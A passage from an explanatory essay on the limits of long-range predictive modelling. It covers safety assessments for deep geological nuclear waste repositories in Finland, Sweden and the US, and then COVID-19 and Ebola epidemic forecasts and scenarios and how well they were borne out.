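| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | none | none | none |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 75% | 5.6% | none |
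| Technetium-99 | 211,000 years | 97% | 72% | 4% |
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million years | almost all | almost all | 96% |

Caesium supplies much of the heat and radiation in the first few centuries, and a sturdy container could hold it until it has decayed. Plutonium is a major hazard for tens of thousands of years after that. The fuel contains little iodine-129, but iodine dissolves easily and travels about as fast as groundwater, while plutonium sticks to minerals. The toxicity of spent fuel takes on the order of 100,000 years to fall to about that of the uranium ore used to make it.

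### What regulators ask for

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dose to a person living near Yucca Mountain to 15 millirem a year, for 10,000 years. The average American gets about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004. Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found in 1995 that the highest doses might come much later and that scientists could assess the site's geology for about a million years. The EPA's final rule of 2008 kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years.

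Sweden instead limits the yearly risk of harm to a person in the most exposed group to one in a million, which works out at a dose of about 1.4 millirem a year. Finland limits doses for the first several thousand years, and after that limits how much of each radioactive substance may escape from the rock.

Nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat in 100,000 years, and regulators don't ask for such a prediction. The Yucca Mountain rules require analysts to assume a person who has the diet of today's residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley and drinks two litres a day from the most contaminated groundwater there. Analysts can then calculate a dose to compare with the limit, but it is not a forecast of the dose that people will receive.

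### Copper, clay and rock

Sweden and Finland have nearly the same design. The Finnish repository, Onkalo, lies about 430 metres down in crystalline rock on the west coast, and the waste company Posiva built it for the country's two nuclear operators. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) lists its barriers as an iron-copper canister, a buffer of bentonite clay, more swelling clay to fill the tunnels, seals, and the rock itself. They have different jobs:

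- The iron insert carries the load, and a copper shell about 5 centimetres thick keeps water away from the fuel.
- Bentonite swells when it gets wet. It closes gaps and cushions small movements of the rock, and it is so tight that dissolved substances can cross it only by diffusion.
- The rock keeps people and weather away from the canisters. Its deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen, and its minerals hold back much of what might escape.

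The barriers also protect one another, so their failures are not independent. SKB, the Swedish waste company, calculated for its 2011 licence application that sulphide in the groundwater would corrode only a few millimetres of copper in a million years if the clay stayed in place. Without the clay, sulphide would reach the copper much faster.

### From a list of processes to a dose

Analysts estimate the dose in steps:

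1. They list the features, events and processes that could matter, from faults in a weld to bacteria in the clay. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, keeps an international list to check against.
2. They decide which items to leave out, and combine the rest into scenarios.
3. For each scenario they run linked models. One calculates how the groundwater moves, another when canisters fail, and others how substances travel through clay and rock and reach people.
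4. They repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain parameters.
5. They compare the resulting doses or risks with the limit.

The list contains only what someone has thought of, which is the weakness Weinberg saw in reactor studies. An international list makes each country less likely to overlook something that another has already noticed.

Ice ages dominate the Swedish scenarios. An ice sheet up to about 3 kilometres thick could cover Forsmark, the site of the planned repository north of Stockholm, and force meltwater into the rock. Because meltwater contains few dissolved salts, it could wash away some of the clay around the canisters. When the ice retreats, the crust rebounds and may cause large earthquakes. SKB counts a canister as broken if a fracture through its hole slips by 5 centimetres, and plans to reject holes that large fractures cross. With pessimistic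 assumptions, it expected at most a few of about 6,000 canisters to fail within a million years.

Human intrusion is harder to assess. The National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for estimating how likely someone is to drill into a repository in the distant future. US regulators therefore prescribed a scenario for Yucca Mountain in which someone unknowingly drills through a waste container and down to the groundwater. Analysts calculate the resulting radiation dose without having to estimate how likely the drilling is.

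A simplified calculation shows how strongly a prediction can depend on one input. Suppose that water takes t years to travel from a leaking canister to a well, and that minerals slow plutonium down by a factor R. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so the share that survives the journey is 2^(−Rt/24,100). If R is 1,000 and the water takes 100 years, 5.6% survives. If the water takes ten years, 75% survives, and if it takes 1,000 years, less than a trillionth does. For iodine, R is close to 1, and nearly all of it arrives in all three cases.

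For its 2008 licence application for Yucca Mountain, the US Department of Energy drew 300 sets of values for nearly 400 uncertain parameters. The average predicted dose peaked at 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and at about 2 millirem a year within a million years, far below the limits for both periods. Three hundred samples are enough to estimate many averages, but if one combination of values in 1,000 led to disaster, 300 independent draws would have a 74% chance of missing it.

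Averaging can also make a repository look safer when analysts know less about it. Suppose every run of a model gives a dose of 50 millirem a year for 1,000 years, but analysts have no idea when in the next 100,000 years this period will come. In any given year only about 1% of the runs show a dose, so the average is 0.5 millirem. The repository therefore meets a 15-millirem limit, even though every run exceeds that limit for 1,000 years. Specialists call this risk dilution, and one remedy is to report the highest dose from each run as well as the average.

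### Whether groundwater models can be validated

Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft, two American hydrologists, objected to the language of these assessments in *Ground-Water Models Cannot Be Validated* (1992) and wanted hydrologists to give up the words "validation" and "verification". They argued that a model is a scientific hypothesis, so tests can refute it but never prove it. Their case histories were an aquifer in South Dakota, a valley in California and salt beds in New Mexico. In these cases, different versions of a model could fit the same data, so calibration had no unique answer. Oreskes and colleagues extended the argument to the rest of the earth sciences two years later.

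The lack of a unique answer matters a great deal for waste. In a simple steady model, the water levels in wells depend on the ratio of how much water soaks in from above to how easily the rock transmits it. If a modeller doubles both, the levels stay the same, but the water moves twice as fast. In the plutonium example, halving the water's travel time from 100 to 50 years would mean that 24% of the plutonium survives instead of 5.6%. Even with a perfect fit to the well data, the modeller could not tell which figure is right.

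Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues at the Paris School of Mines replied the same year. They thought a model's predictions were well worth comparing with new data, because success raises confidence in the model even though it can't prove the model right in all circumstances. They would settle for "engineering confidence". Charles McCombie and Ian McKinley, who worked on the Swiss waste programme, argued in 1993 that a model for a safety assessment only has to be good enough for that purpose, and may err on the pessimistic side.

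Both replies are sensible, and they anticipate Parker's case for adequacy. But modellers can't always tell in advance which assumption is the pessimistic one. If they assume that water moves quickly, for example, escaping waste arrives sooner but is also more diluted.

In *The Conceptualization Model Problem* (2005), Bredehoeft defined a surprise as new data that overturn a model's basic picture of the site, and estimated from limited evidence that this happens in 20–30% of groundwater studies. JASON's figure for nuclear tests was 2%. The two estimates use different definitions and neither is rigorous, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the basic picture of a site deserves more doubt than the model's parameters.

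### The safety case

International projects of the 1980s and early 1990s, such as INTRAVAL, tried to validate models of how substances travel through rock by comparing them with experiments. Models with different assumptions often fitted the same experiment, and no experiment covered the distances and times relevant to a repository. Waste organisations gradually stopped claiming to have validated a model of a whole repository and began to make safety cases instead.

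*Post-Closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (NEA, 2004) defines a safety case as a synthesis of evidence, analyses and arguments that quantify and support the claim that a repository will be safe after closure, including when nobody can be relied on to look after it. Computer models are then one kind of evidence among several. A safety case must also include a statement of what is unknown and a plan for dealing with it.

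This is a more honest form of argument, because it lets a developer use evidence that can't be included in a model, such as the age of an ore deposit. But there is no agreed way to calculate how much confidence a natural deposit adds to a simulation, and the company that wants the licence writes the case, so a great deal depends on the regulator.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, seems to have taken its review of the repository seriously. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Posiva submitted its safety case for construction in December 2012, and STUK (2015) published a separate review of it. During the operating-licence review, World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reported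 deficiencies in the material Posiva had sent. In a later STUK statement on the operating licence, the project manager said Posiva must describe even the smallest design changes in detail because STUK has to assess their effect on long-term safety.

### Checking processes that take longer than any experiment

A copper shell 5 centimetres thick lasts 100,000 years only if it loses less than 0.5 micrometres a year on average. To last a million years, it must lose less than 0.05 micrometres a year. Researchers measuring such rates in a laboratory must either detect very small changes or speed up the corrosion.

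Heating is the usual way to speed up a chemical reaction. The reaction's rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier to the reaction, T the absolute temperature and k a constant. With a barrier of 60 kilojoules per mole, a reaction runs about 180 times faster at 90°C than at 15°C, so 20 years of testing would represent about 3,500 years. With a barrier of 40 kilojoules per mole, the same test would represent about 630 years. The calculation also depends on the same reaction controlling the rate at both temperatures, much as tests on artificially aged plutonium depend on fast ageing resembling slow ageing.

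Experiments in underground laboratories use real rock but do not speed up the processes they study. At Grimsel in Switzerland, an international team began heating bentonite clay with full-size dummy canisters in 1997. They dug out one heater in 2002 and the other in 2015, then measured how the clay had changed. Even 18 years is less than 0.02% of 100,000 years, so such experiments test only how the barriers work together early on, when heat and swelling change them fastest. They also expose practical problems with installing the barriers.

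Natural analogues are the only evidence that covers the whole period. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly less than normal of the isotope that fissions. About two billion years ago the ore had been rich enough to sustain chain reactions, which ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and left many of the same products as a power reactor. The plutonium stayed close to where it formed until it decayed, while much of the iodine and caesium escaped, as transport models predict.

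At Cigar Lake in Canada, clay has surrounded a very rich uranium deposit for about 1.3 billion years. The deposit is about as deep as Onkalo, and geologists find no radioactive sign of it at the surface. This is good evidence that clay and oxygen-free water can hold uranium in place for a very long time.

But geologists can study only the ore that is still there. If water had dissolved and scattered nine out of ten such deposits, the survivors would look the same, so a well-preserved deposit shows that ore can survive but not how often it fails to. Scientists also have to infer the starting conditions, and neither site contained a copper canister for them to study.

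A bronze cannon from the *Kronan*, a Swedish warship that sank in 1676, may be the closest thing to an old canister. Researchers found that its copper-rich metal had corroded about 0.15 micrometres a year in the seabed clay. At that rate, a canister would lose 1.5 centimetres in 100,000 years and be gone after about 330,000. Seabed conditions differ from those in deep rock, so the figure is little more than a check on the order of magnitude.

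### Chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain appealed to planners because it is dry. The repository would have been about 300 metres below the surface but well above the water table. In the early 1990s the project's scientists mostly assumed that less than a millimetre of water a year seeped down through the pores of the rock, and that the water took thousands of years to descend.

In 1996 a Los Alamos team led by June Fabryka-Martin reported unusually high levels of chlorine-36 in rock from a tunnel at about that depth. The isotope is rare in nature, but American nuclear tests in the Pacific had released large amounts of it into the air in the 1950s, and rain had brought it down. If the chlorine in the tunnel came from those tests, some water had travelled there from the surface in less than 50 years. Most of the high readings were near faults.

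This and other new measurements led modellers to raise the average seepage to several millimetres a year and add fast routes along fractures. Engineers came to rely more on metal, including titanium shields to keep drips off the containers. That moved much of the uncertainty from the flow of water to the corrosion of alloys that people had used for only a few decades.

Later tests cast doubt on the finding itself. From 1999 the US Geological Survey and Livermore tested new samples from one of the same fault zones and did not find the bomb-test signal, while Los Alamos continued to find it in some samples. The groups disagreed about how to extract chlorine from the rock without mixing in chlorine from other sources, and they had not resolved the conflict when they published their final report in 2006.

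The revised model was defensible whether or not fast routes exist. Wrongly leaving them out could be far worse than wrongly including them, which probably costs some money and makes the predicted doses too high. But a few years of new data were enough to overturn the earlier confidence in slow flow, which suggests that it had rested more on assumptions than on measurements.

### Copper in water without oxygen

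Standard chemistry predicts that copper in pure, oxygen-free water produces only a minute amount of hydrogen before the reaction stops. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist in Stockholm, reported that copper in such water kept producing hydrogen. He and Peter Szakálos renewed the claim with further experiments in 2007, and critics argued that copper waste canisters might fail within about 1,000 years instead of lasting 100,000 or more.

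SKB paid for attempts to repeat the experiments. A group at Uppsala University found no corrosion beyond what the standard theory allows, and traced the hydrogen in its tests to sources other than a reaction between copper and water. These results make the original claim unlikely, but they don't show how copper behaves in hot clay with salt, sulphide and radiation.

A more realistic test also led to a dispute. In 2019 SKB recovered copper that it had heated in clay for 20 years at its underground laboratory at Äspö. The company attributed the corrosion to oxygen trapped at the start, which would have run out early. Critics thought the damage suggested that corrosion had continued. Measuring the total corrosion at the end doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, because it doesn't show when the metal was lost.

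Sweden's Land and Environment Court had already given the government its opinion on the repository, in January 2018. It found that SKB had not shown the canister would be safe enough in the long term. The judges named five uncertainties:

- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting by sulphide
- cracking of stressed copper in the presence of sulphide
- embrittlement by hydrogen
- the effect of radiation on several of these

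The sulphide problems they listed included the "sauna effect", in which water evaporates from the hot canister and may leave concentrated salt behind. They advised the government to allow the repository only if SKB could show that it would be safe despite these problems.

The Swedish radiation safety authority recommended approval on the same day, although it had reviewed much the same evidence. The authority judged that SKB could resolve the remaining questions at later licensing steps. The court applied a law that requires the applicant to demonstrate safety before getting permission. The two therefore differed largely over how much proof to demand, and when. SKB submitted more analysis in 2019, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

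Hultquist was probably wrong, but the court's opinion was still useful. It made SKB address four other mechanisms that had attracted less attention, before anyone had buried a canister.

### The drum that burst in New Mexico

The United States has a working deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, for waste from weapons production that contains plutonium and similar elements. It opened in 1999, in salt about 650 metres below the desert of New Mexico. On 14 February 2014 a waste drum burst in the repository. Plutonium and americium contaminated the tunnels, and a small amount reached the surface through the ventilation. About 20 workers received small internal doses. The plant put no more waste underground for almost three years and took in no new shipments for more than three years.

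The drum came from Los Alamos, where contractors had packed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. They should have used a mineral absorbent, because nitrates can react with organic material and heat up, as they did in this drum. A revised packing procedure had wrongly specified an organic absorbent, and nobody with the right chemical knowledge had caught the mistake.

The accident casts doubt on an input that every long-term repository calculation needs, the description of what is in the containers. Los Alamos had packed hundreds of drums in a similar way. An error like this doesn't average out over many containers, just as a design fault can make every weapon in a stockpile a dud. The accident did not test the plant's 10,000-year calculation, which starts when the repository is closed. The drum burst during operation, and neither the salt nor the groundwater model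 failed.

Cameron Tracy, Megan Dustin and Rodney Ewing argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the accident illustrated how hard it is to predict failures of such a system over millennia. A narrower reading might be fairer, because reviewers had studied the geology for decades but given much less attention to the instructions for packing a drum, where a single wrong word could cause a release within weeks.

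### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository on 22 October 2026. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), and Posiva, the operator, expects to bury fuel until the 2120s. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, had concluded in August that the facility meets the safety requirements, after an assessment that covered at least 100,000 years and up to a million, as ANS's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) reports.

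Posiva can't start disposal until STUK has inspected the facility. The company gives no start date, but Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives an expected start in the first half of 2027. Workers began drilling the first deposition hole in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). An earlier trial run in the encapsulation plant, from August 2024 to January 2025, showed that some things needed improvement (Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026)).

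The licence also requires Posiva to submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years. Posiva plans to handle at most 60 canisters a year, so it may have buried several hundred by then. STUK's project manager wants the company to learn from its first years of operation. Those years can reveal mistakes in welding, drilling and handling, but they will provide almost no evidence about corrosion over 100,000 years.

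SKB has been building Sweden's Forsmark repository since 2025. It chose the site in 2009, according to a visiting British committee's account in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Managemen (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). Research continues during construction, and the government approved the next stage of the national research programme in June (Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026)).

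The United States has no disposal site for its spent fuel. More than 95,000 metric tons of nuclear waste have accumulated around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). The government stopped supporting the Yucca Mountain project in 2010, four years before Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff found that the design met the long-term safety requirements. The site is unfinished and abandoned (Patteson, 2026, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*). In August, Nevada's senators planned a bill to rule it out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

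The Trump administration is looking for willing states instead. In July it chose five candidates to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include final disposal of used fuel as well as enrichment and reprocessing (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). By early December, Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma had advanced to drafting host agreements (Patel, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, 2026). The announcement set no timetable for the agreements (KSL, *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*).

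A state that agrees to take the waste would still need a suitable site and a safety case for it, which took Finland decades. The safety case might have to meet an easier standard, because the EPA wrote its million-year limit for Yucca Mountain alone, and its older general standard for other sites covers only 10,000 years.

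## Modelling pandemics before and while they spread

An epidemiologist who forecasts next month's deaths can check the forecast within weeks, whereas repository engineers will never see most of their predictions tested. But people, unlike rock, react to predictions about them. They stay at home when a disease frightens them, and governments may close schools because a model predicts that hospitals will overflow. Before a pandemic begins, epidemiologists also have to use numbers from older diseases.

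### The basic epidemic model

The simplest model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Let s be the susceptible share and i the infected share. If everyone mixes evenly,

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

where β is the rate at which one infected person infects others while everyone else is still susceptible, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. The recovered share r grows at the rate γi, and the model treats recovered people as immune.

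The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. It equals β/γ, the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. As immunity builds up, each case infects fewer people. The average becomes R₀s, where s is the fraction of people still susceptible, and the epidemic peaks when this average reaches 1. If R₀ is 2.4, that happens once 58% of people have caught the disease. Many more catch it after the peak because so many people are infectious then.

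Dividing the first equation by the growth of the recovered share gives ds/dr = −R₀s, so s = e^(−R₀r). At the end nobody is infected, and the share z who ever caught the disease satisfies the final-size equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

The final size, z, depends strongly on R₀ when R₀ is near 1, rising from about 18% at an R₀ of 1.1 to 42% at 1.3. When R₀ is high, z hardly depends on it, rising only from about 88% at an R₀ of 2.4 to 94% at 3.

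Small errors in the growth rate matter much more while an epidemic is under way. If infections double every five days, they multiply about 16,000-fold in ten weeks. If they double every four days, they multiply about 185,000-fold, 11 times as many. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a modeller retrospectively estimated that Britain's doubling time in mid-March 2020 was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Even that narrow range gives almost a fivefold difference after ten weeks. A real epidemic would usually run out of susceptible people or be slowed by a response before then, so the error often lies in predicting when infections will reach a given level. With the four-day doubling time, they reach the 16,000-fold level two weeks sooner than with the five-day one.

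### Forecasts and scenarios

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish forecasts, which estimate what will happen, from scenarios, which estimate what would happen if certain conditions held, such as a given rate of vaccination. A forecast has to allow for everything that might change, including government policy. If a scenario differs from what happens, the model may be wrong, the conditions may not have held, or both.

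In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The whole West African epidemic, which lasted into 2016 and also affected Guinea, produced about 28,600 reported cases. The fair comparison is with 550,000, because the larger figure includes unreported cases, but even 550,000 is almost 20 times the reported total.

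Neither number was a forecast. The CDC also calculated that the epidemic would nearly end by the same date if 70% of patients received care in places that limited the spread. The response expanded, but cases in Liberia began falling before most of the new American-built treatment centres had opened. Part of the decline probably came from families and communities changing how they nursed the sick and buried the dead, which the 1.4 million scenario assumed they would not do.

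Planners also use scenarios to decide how much hospital capacity to prepare. One paper from late 2020, published in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set out a scenario with 100,000 deaths over the 26 weeks of winter and 5,200 in the worst week. The paper warned that the epidemic could turn out very differently and that a new variant might make it worse. In January 2021, after that variant had spread, weekly deaths rose well above the scenario's peak.

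### Report 9 and its half a million deaths

On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020), led by Neil Ferguson, published the best-known scenario of the pandemic, usually called Report 9. Healthcare Purchasing News' *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population, cause 2.2 million deaths* (2020) reproduces much of its method. The team adapted a simulation it had built for influenza planning. Simulated people live in areas with realistic population densities and meet others at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. About a third of simulated transmission happens in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

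The team assumed an incubation period of 5.1 days and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. They also assumed that half of the patients in critical care would die. They then adjusted the number of early infections until the simulated deaths matched those reported by 14 March.

In the simulation, with an R₀ of 2.4 and no response to the epidemic, 81% of people caught the virus. About 510,000 died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The final-size equation gives a higher share of people infected, 88%, because it assumes that people mix evenly. In the simulation, many of an infected person's contacts are with relatives and colleagues who have already had the disease.

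The team also compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, and the best version roughly halved deaths in the model, leaving hundreds of thousands. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1. The team preferred suppression where a country could achieve it, though it might have to continue until a vaccine arrived.

Estimating total deaths requires little modelling. If 81% of about 65 million people catch a virus that kills 1% of them, about 530,000 die. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* (2020) argues that policymakers gain little from more complex models, whose extra parameters add uncertainty and make them harder to understand. That seems right for total deaths, but less convincing for questions about particular measures, such as closing schools, because a model that assumes everyone mixes evenly does not represent schools.

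Nobody can directly test the estimate of 510,000 deaths, because it assumed no response to the epidemic and Britain went into lockdown a week after the report appeared. A lower death toll therefore does not refute it. Report 9 called the assumption unlikely and predicted that people would change their behaviour even without government orders. A critic in The Spectator Australia goes further and says the scenario could never have happened.

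That is a fair objection to anyone who treats 510,000 as the number of people who would have died without a lockdown. The right comparison would be with a Britain where people cut their contacts voluntarily, which the figure does not account for. The scenario was still useful for showing that going on as normal was not an option.

### Checks on the Imperial model

Other parts of the work can be checked. The Imperial team did not release their original code, but they rebuilt it with outside help as a public program called CovidSim. *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020) supplied the files needed to reproduce the report's tables. Stephen Eglen of Cambridge then ran the program for CODECHECK, a scheme in which a reviewer tries to repeat published computations, and confirmed the key findings. The University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology. A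 program with a mistake can reproduce the same wrong answer every time, so this check is weaker than full verification and does not validate the model.

Another group tested how much the results depend on the inputs. CovidSim has 940 parameters, many of them unused for COVID-19. They varied the 19 that seemed to matter most and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost double the current code's baseline of 9,500, and the distribution extended to five or six times the original figure. Relative uncertainty in the output was about three times that in the inputs in the stricter scenario and about twice in the looser one.

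Three inputs explained at least half of the variation: the delay between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated. The last two describe human behaviour or policy. Even the widened distributions did not capture Britain's actual deaths well, because the simulated epidemics started too slowly. Changing the parameters could not correct for a poorly chosen scenario or a process that the model left out. The Imperial team had never claimed that these runs would match events in the coming months.

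Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that CovidSim could follow British deaths if R₀ was between 3.0 and 3.5, compared with 2.2 and 2.4 in Report 9's mitigation scenarios. Graeme Ackland, one of the group, wrote on the BMJ's blog that with hindsight the model had "proved remarkably accurate". This is too generous, because the group chose the higher R₀ after seeing the deaths. The match therefore came from calibration, and they acknowledge that other adjustments would also have fitted. Their prediction in June that a second wave would follow if Britain lifted its restrictions was a better test. A second wave came that autumn, though the group had not predicted exactly how large it would be.

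They also explained an odd result in the original tables. If the government isolated cases, quarantined their households and kept people over 70 apart from others, closing schools as well led to more deaths in total. The closures postponed infections among the young, so a later wave reached older people after they had stopped distancing. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* (2025) fitted a different model to data from 74 countries and compared it with a simulated world where schools stayed open. Its median estimates were that closures raised deaths by 7% in Britain and lowered them by 73% in Thailand. Both models linked closures to more deaths in Britain, but nobody could observe what would have happened there if schools had stayed open.

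### How accurate the US forecasts were

Short-term forecasts are much better documented, because epidemiologists registered them in advance. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of the American epidemic from dozens of teams around the world. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of reported deaths over 79 weeks.

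Each team gave a range of possible outcomes. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. Suppose a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths. If 50 people die, it scores 20, its width. If 30 die, it scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. A forecaster therefore gains by giving narrow intervals, but only if they usually contain the answer. The hub averaged such scores over many intervals and compared them with a naive rule that next week's deaths will equal last week's.

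Ten of the 28 models, including the naive rule itself, did no better than that rule. Most of the 28 were overconfident. A model's 95% intervals should have contained the outcome 95% of the time, but only three models reached 90%, and three others were below 35%.

Accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, with errors three to four times as large as at one week. For most models, coverage changed little between one and four weeks, and at longer horizons it held steady or got worse. The longest forecasts mainly failed to allow for new increases in deaths. Models still improved more on the naive rule at four weeks, when 19 beat it, than at one week, when 11 did.

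The hub also combined the forecasts into an ensemble, which for most of the period used their median at each probability level. The ensemble had 39% less error than the naive rule, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. The best single model did nearly as well, with 37% less error, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble was rarely the best on a single forecast, but it was also rarely among the worst.

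An ensemble can't remove an error that its members share, as with climate models. The pandemic models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some state waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. Hospital managers need forecasts most at these times. Deaths are also among the easier outcomes to forecast, because they follow cases by several weeks.

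Waiting for several models can also cause delays. The witness statement on doubling times criticises Britain's advisers for wanting comparable estimates from independent groups before they confirmed anything. The Imperial group published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February 2020, but the advisers' consensus statement did not include one until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold between those dates.

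### Scenarios that new variants overtook

The US Scenario Modeling Hub made longer-range projections, covering three months to a year. It released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain conditions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less contagious variant.

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether real conditions fell between the levels the organisers had chosen, and found that they did in 14 of the 19 cases where data allowed a check. New variants were the main problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks into the projections. Howerton and colleagues therefore excluded 20% of the projection weeks from their main evaluation. The hub cancelled another round because Omicron appeared before the round was released.

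For the remaining weeks, the evaluators classed only the scenarios closest to what had happened as plausible. These made up 31% of all scenario-weeks. The share was bound to be low, because the four scenarios in a round contradict one another and at most one or two of them could be kept.

In those plausible weeks, about 79% of outcomes fell within the 95% intervals of the hub's ensemble, compared with only about 40% for the typical single model. Outcomes still fell outside the ensemble's intervals about four times as often as they should have. The ensemble clearly outperformed a naive forecast of no change, but did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use more recent data for most of the period.

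The projections were poor at predicting when trends would change. The median projection identified only 24% of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising. The projections were worst during the Delta wave of 2021, even though the scenarios had included a suitable range for how contagious Delta was. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people had relaxed their precautions in early summer, when there were few cases. The projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, probably because South African data had arrived in time and people's behaviour stayed fairly stable.

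When Howerton and colleagues compared the plausible weeks with the rest, scenarios with more accurate assumptions gave more accurate projections in only 57% of cases. This suggests that errors in the assumptions and in the models sometimes cancelled each other out.

### People who react to the epidemic and to the forecast

Older influenza plans mostly ignored voluntary changes in behaviour. According to a modelling paper in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the studies behind those plans considered official interventions but no wider response from the public.

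Suppose we add to the basic model that people cut their contacts as daily deaths d rise. The reproduction number becomes R₀/(1 + d/d₀), where d₀ is the number of daily deaths at which people halve their contacts. Ignoring immunity, the epidemic then grows until d = (R₀ − 1)d₀. With an R₀ of 2.4 and a d₀ of 100, deaths level off at 140 a day. If people are calmer and d₀ is 300, they level off at 420. The death rate therefore depends as much on how people react to deaths as on the virus, and no laboratory can measure that reaction beforehand. Deaths also follow infections by several weeks, so in practice people react late and the epidemic comes in waves.

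British modellers raised the same issue about hospitals. In another paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they thought people would probably cut their contacts if critical care filled up, enough to lower the reproduction number from 1.3 to 1.1 or lower. According to the final-size equation, a fall to 1.1 would reduce the share of people who catch the disease from 42% to 18%. If contacts fell far enough to bring the number close to 1, a policy of letting the epidemic run at a moderate pace would defeat its purpose, because it would last until a vaccine came, as strict control would, but with far more deaths.

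A published forecast can change the outcome too. Suppose 1,000 people will die if nobody reacts, but people become cautious enough to prevent one death for every two forecast. A forecast of 1,000 deaths would then be followed by 500 and look badly wrong, while a forecast of 667 would be about right. But finding that number requires knowing how people will respond, which is harder to estimate than how the virus spreads.

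When a government acts on a forecast, sometimes no single published number can be accurate. If an epidemic would kill 1,000 people without a lockdown and 200 with one, and the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 800 deaths, then any forecast above 800 leads to 200 deaths and any other forecast leads to 1,000. The forecaster can instead publish two scenarios, one with a lockdown and one without. Both can be right, but only the scenario that matches the government's decision can be compared with events.

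Judgements after the event face the same difficulty. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a dispute over the British inquiry's finding that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, a 48% reduction. The inquiry relied on modelling by Ferguson's team. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

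Nobody can observe how many people would have died if an order to limit contacts had come a week earlier. But if infections were still doubling every four days, it is hard to doubt that an earlier order would have reduced deaths, since a week's delay would multiply infections by 3.4. By that arithmetic alone, acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by about 70%. The real benefit depends on how much people had already reduced their contacts before the order, so a range tied to different assumptions about this would be more informative than one figure.

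### Preparing for bird flu

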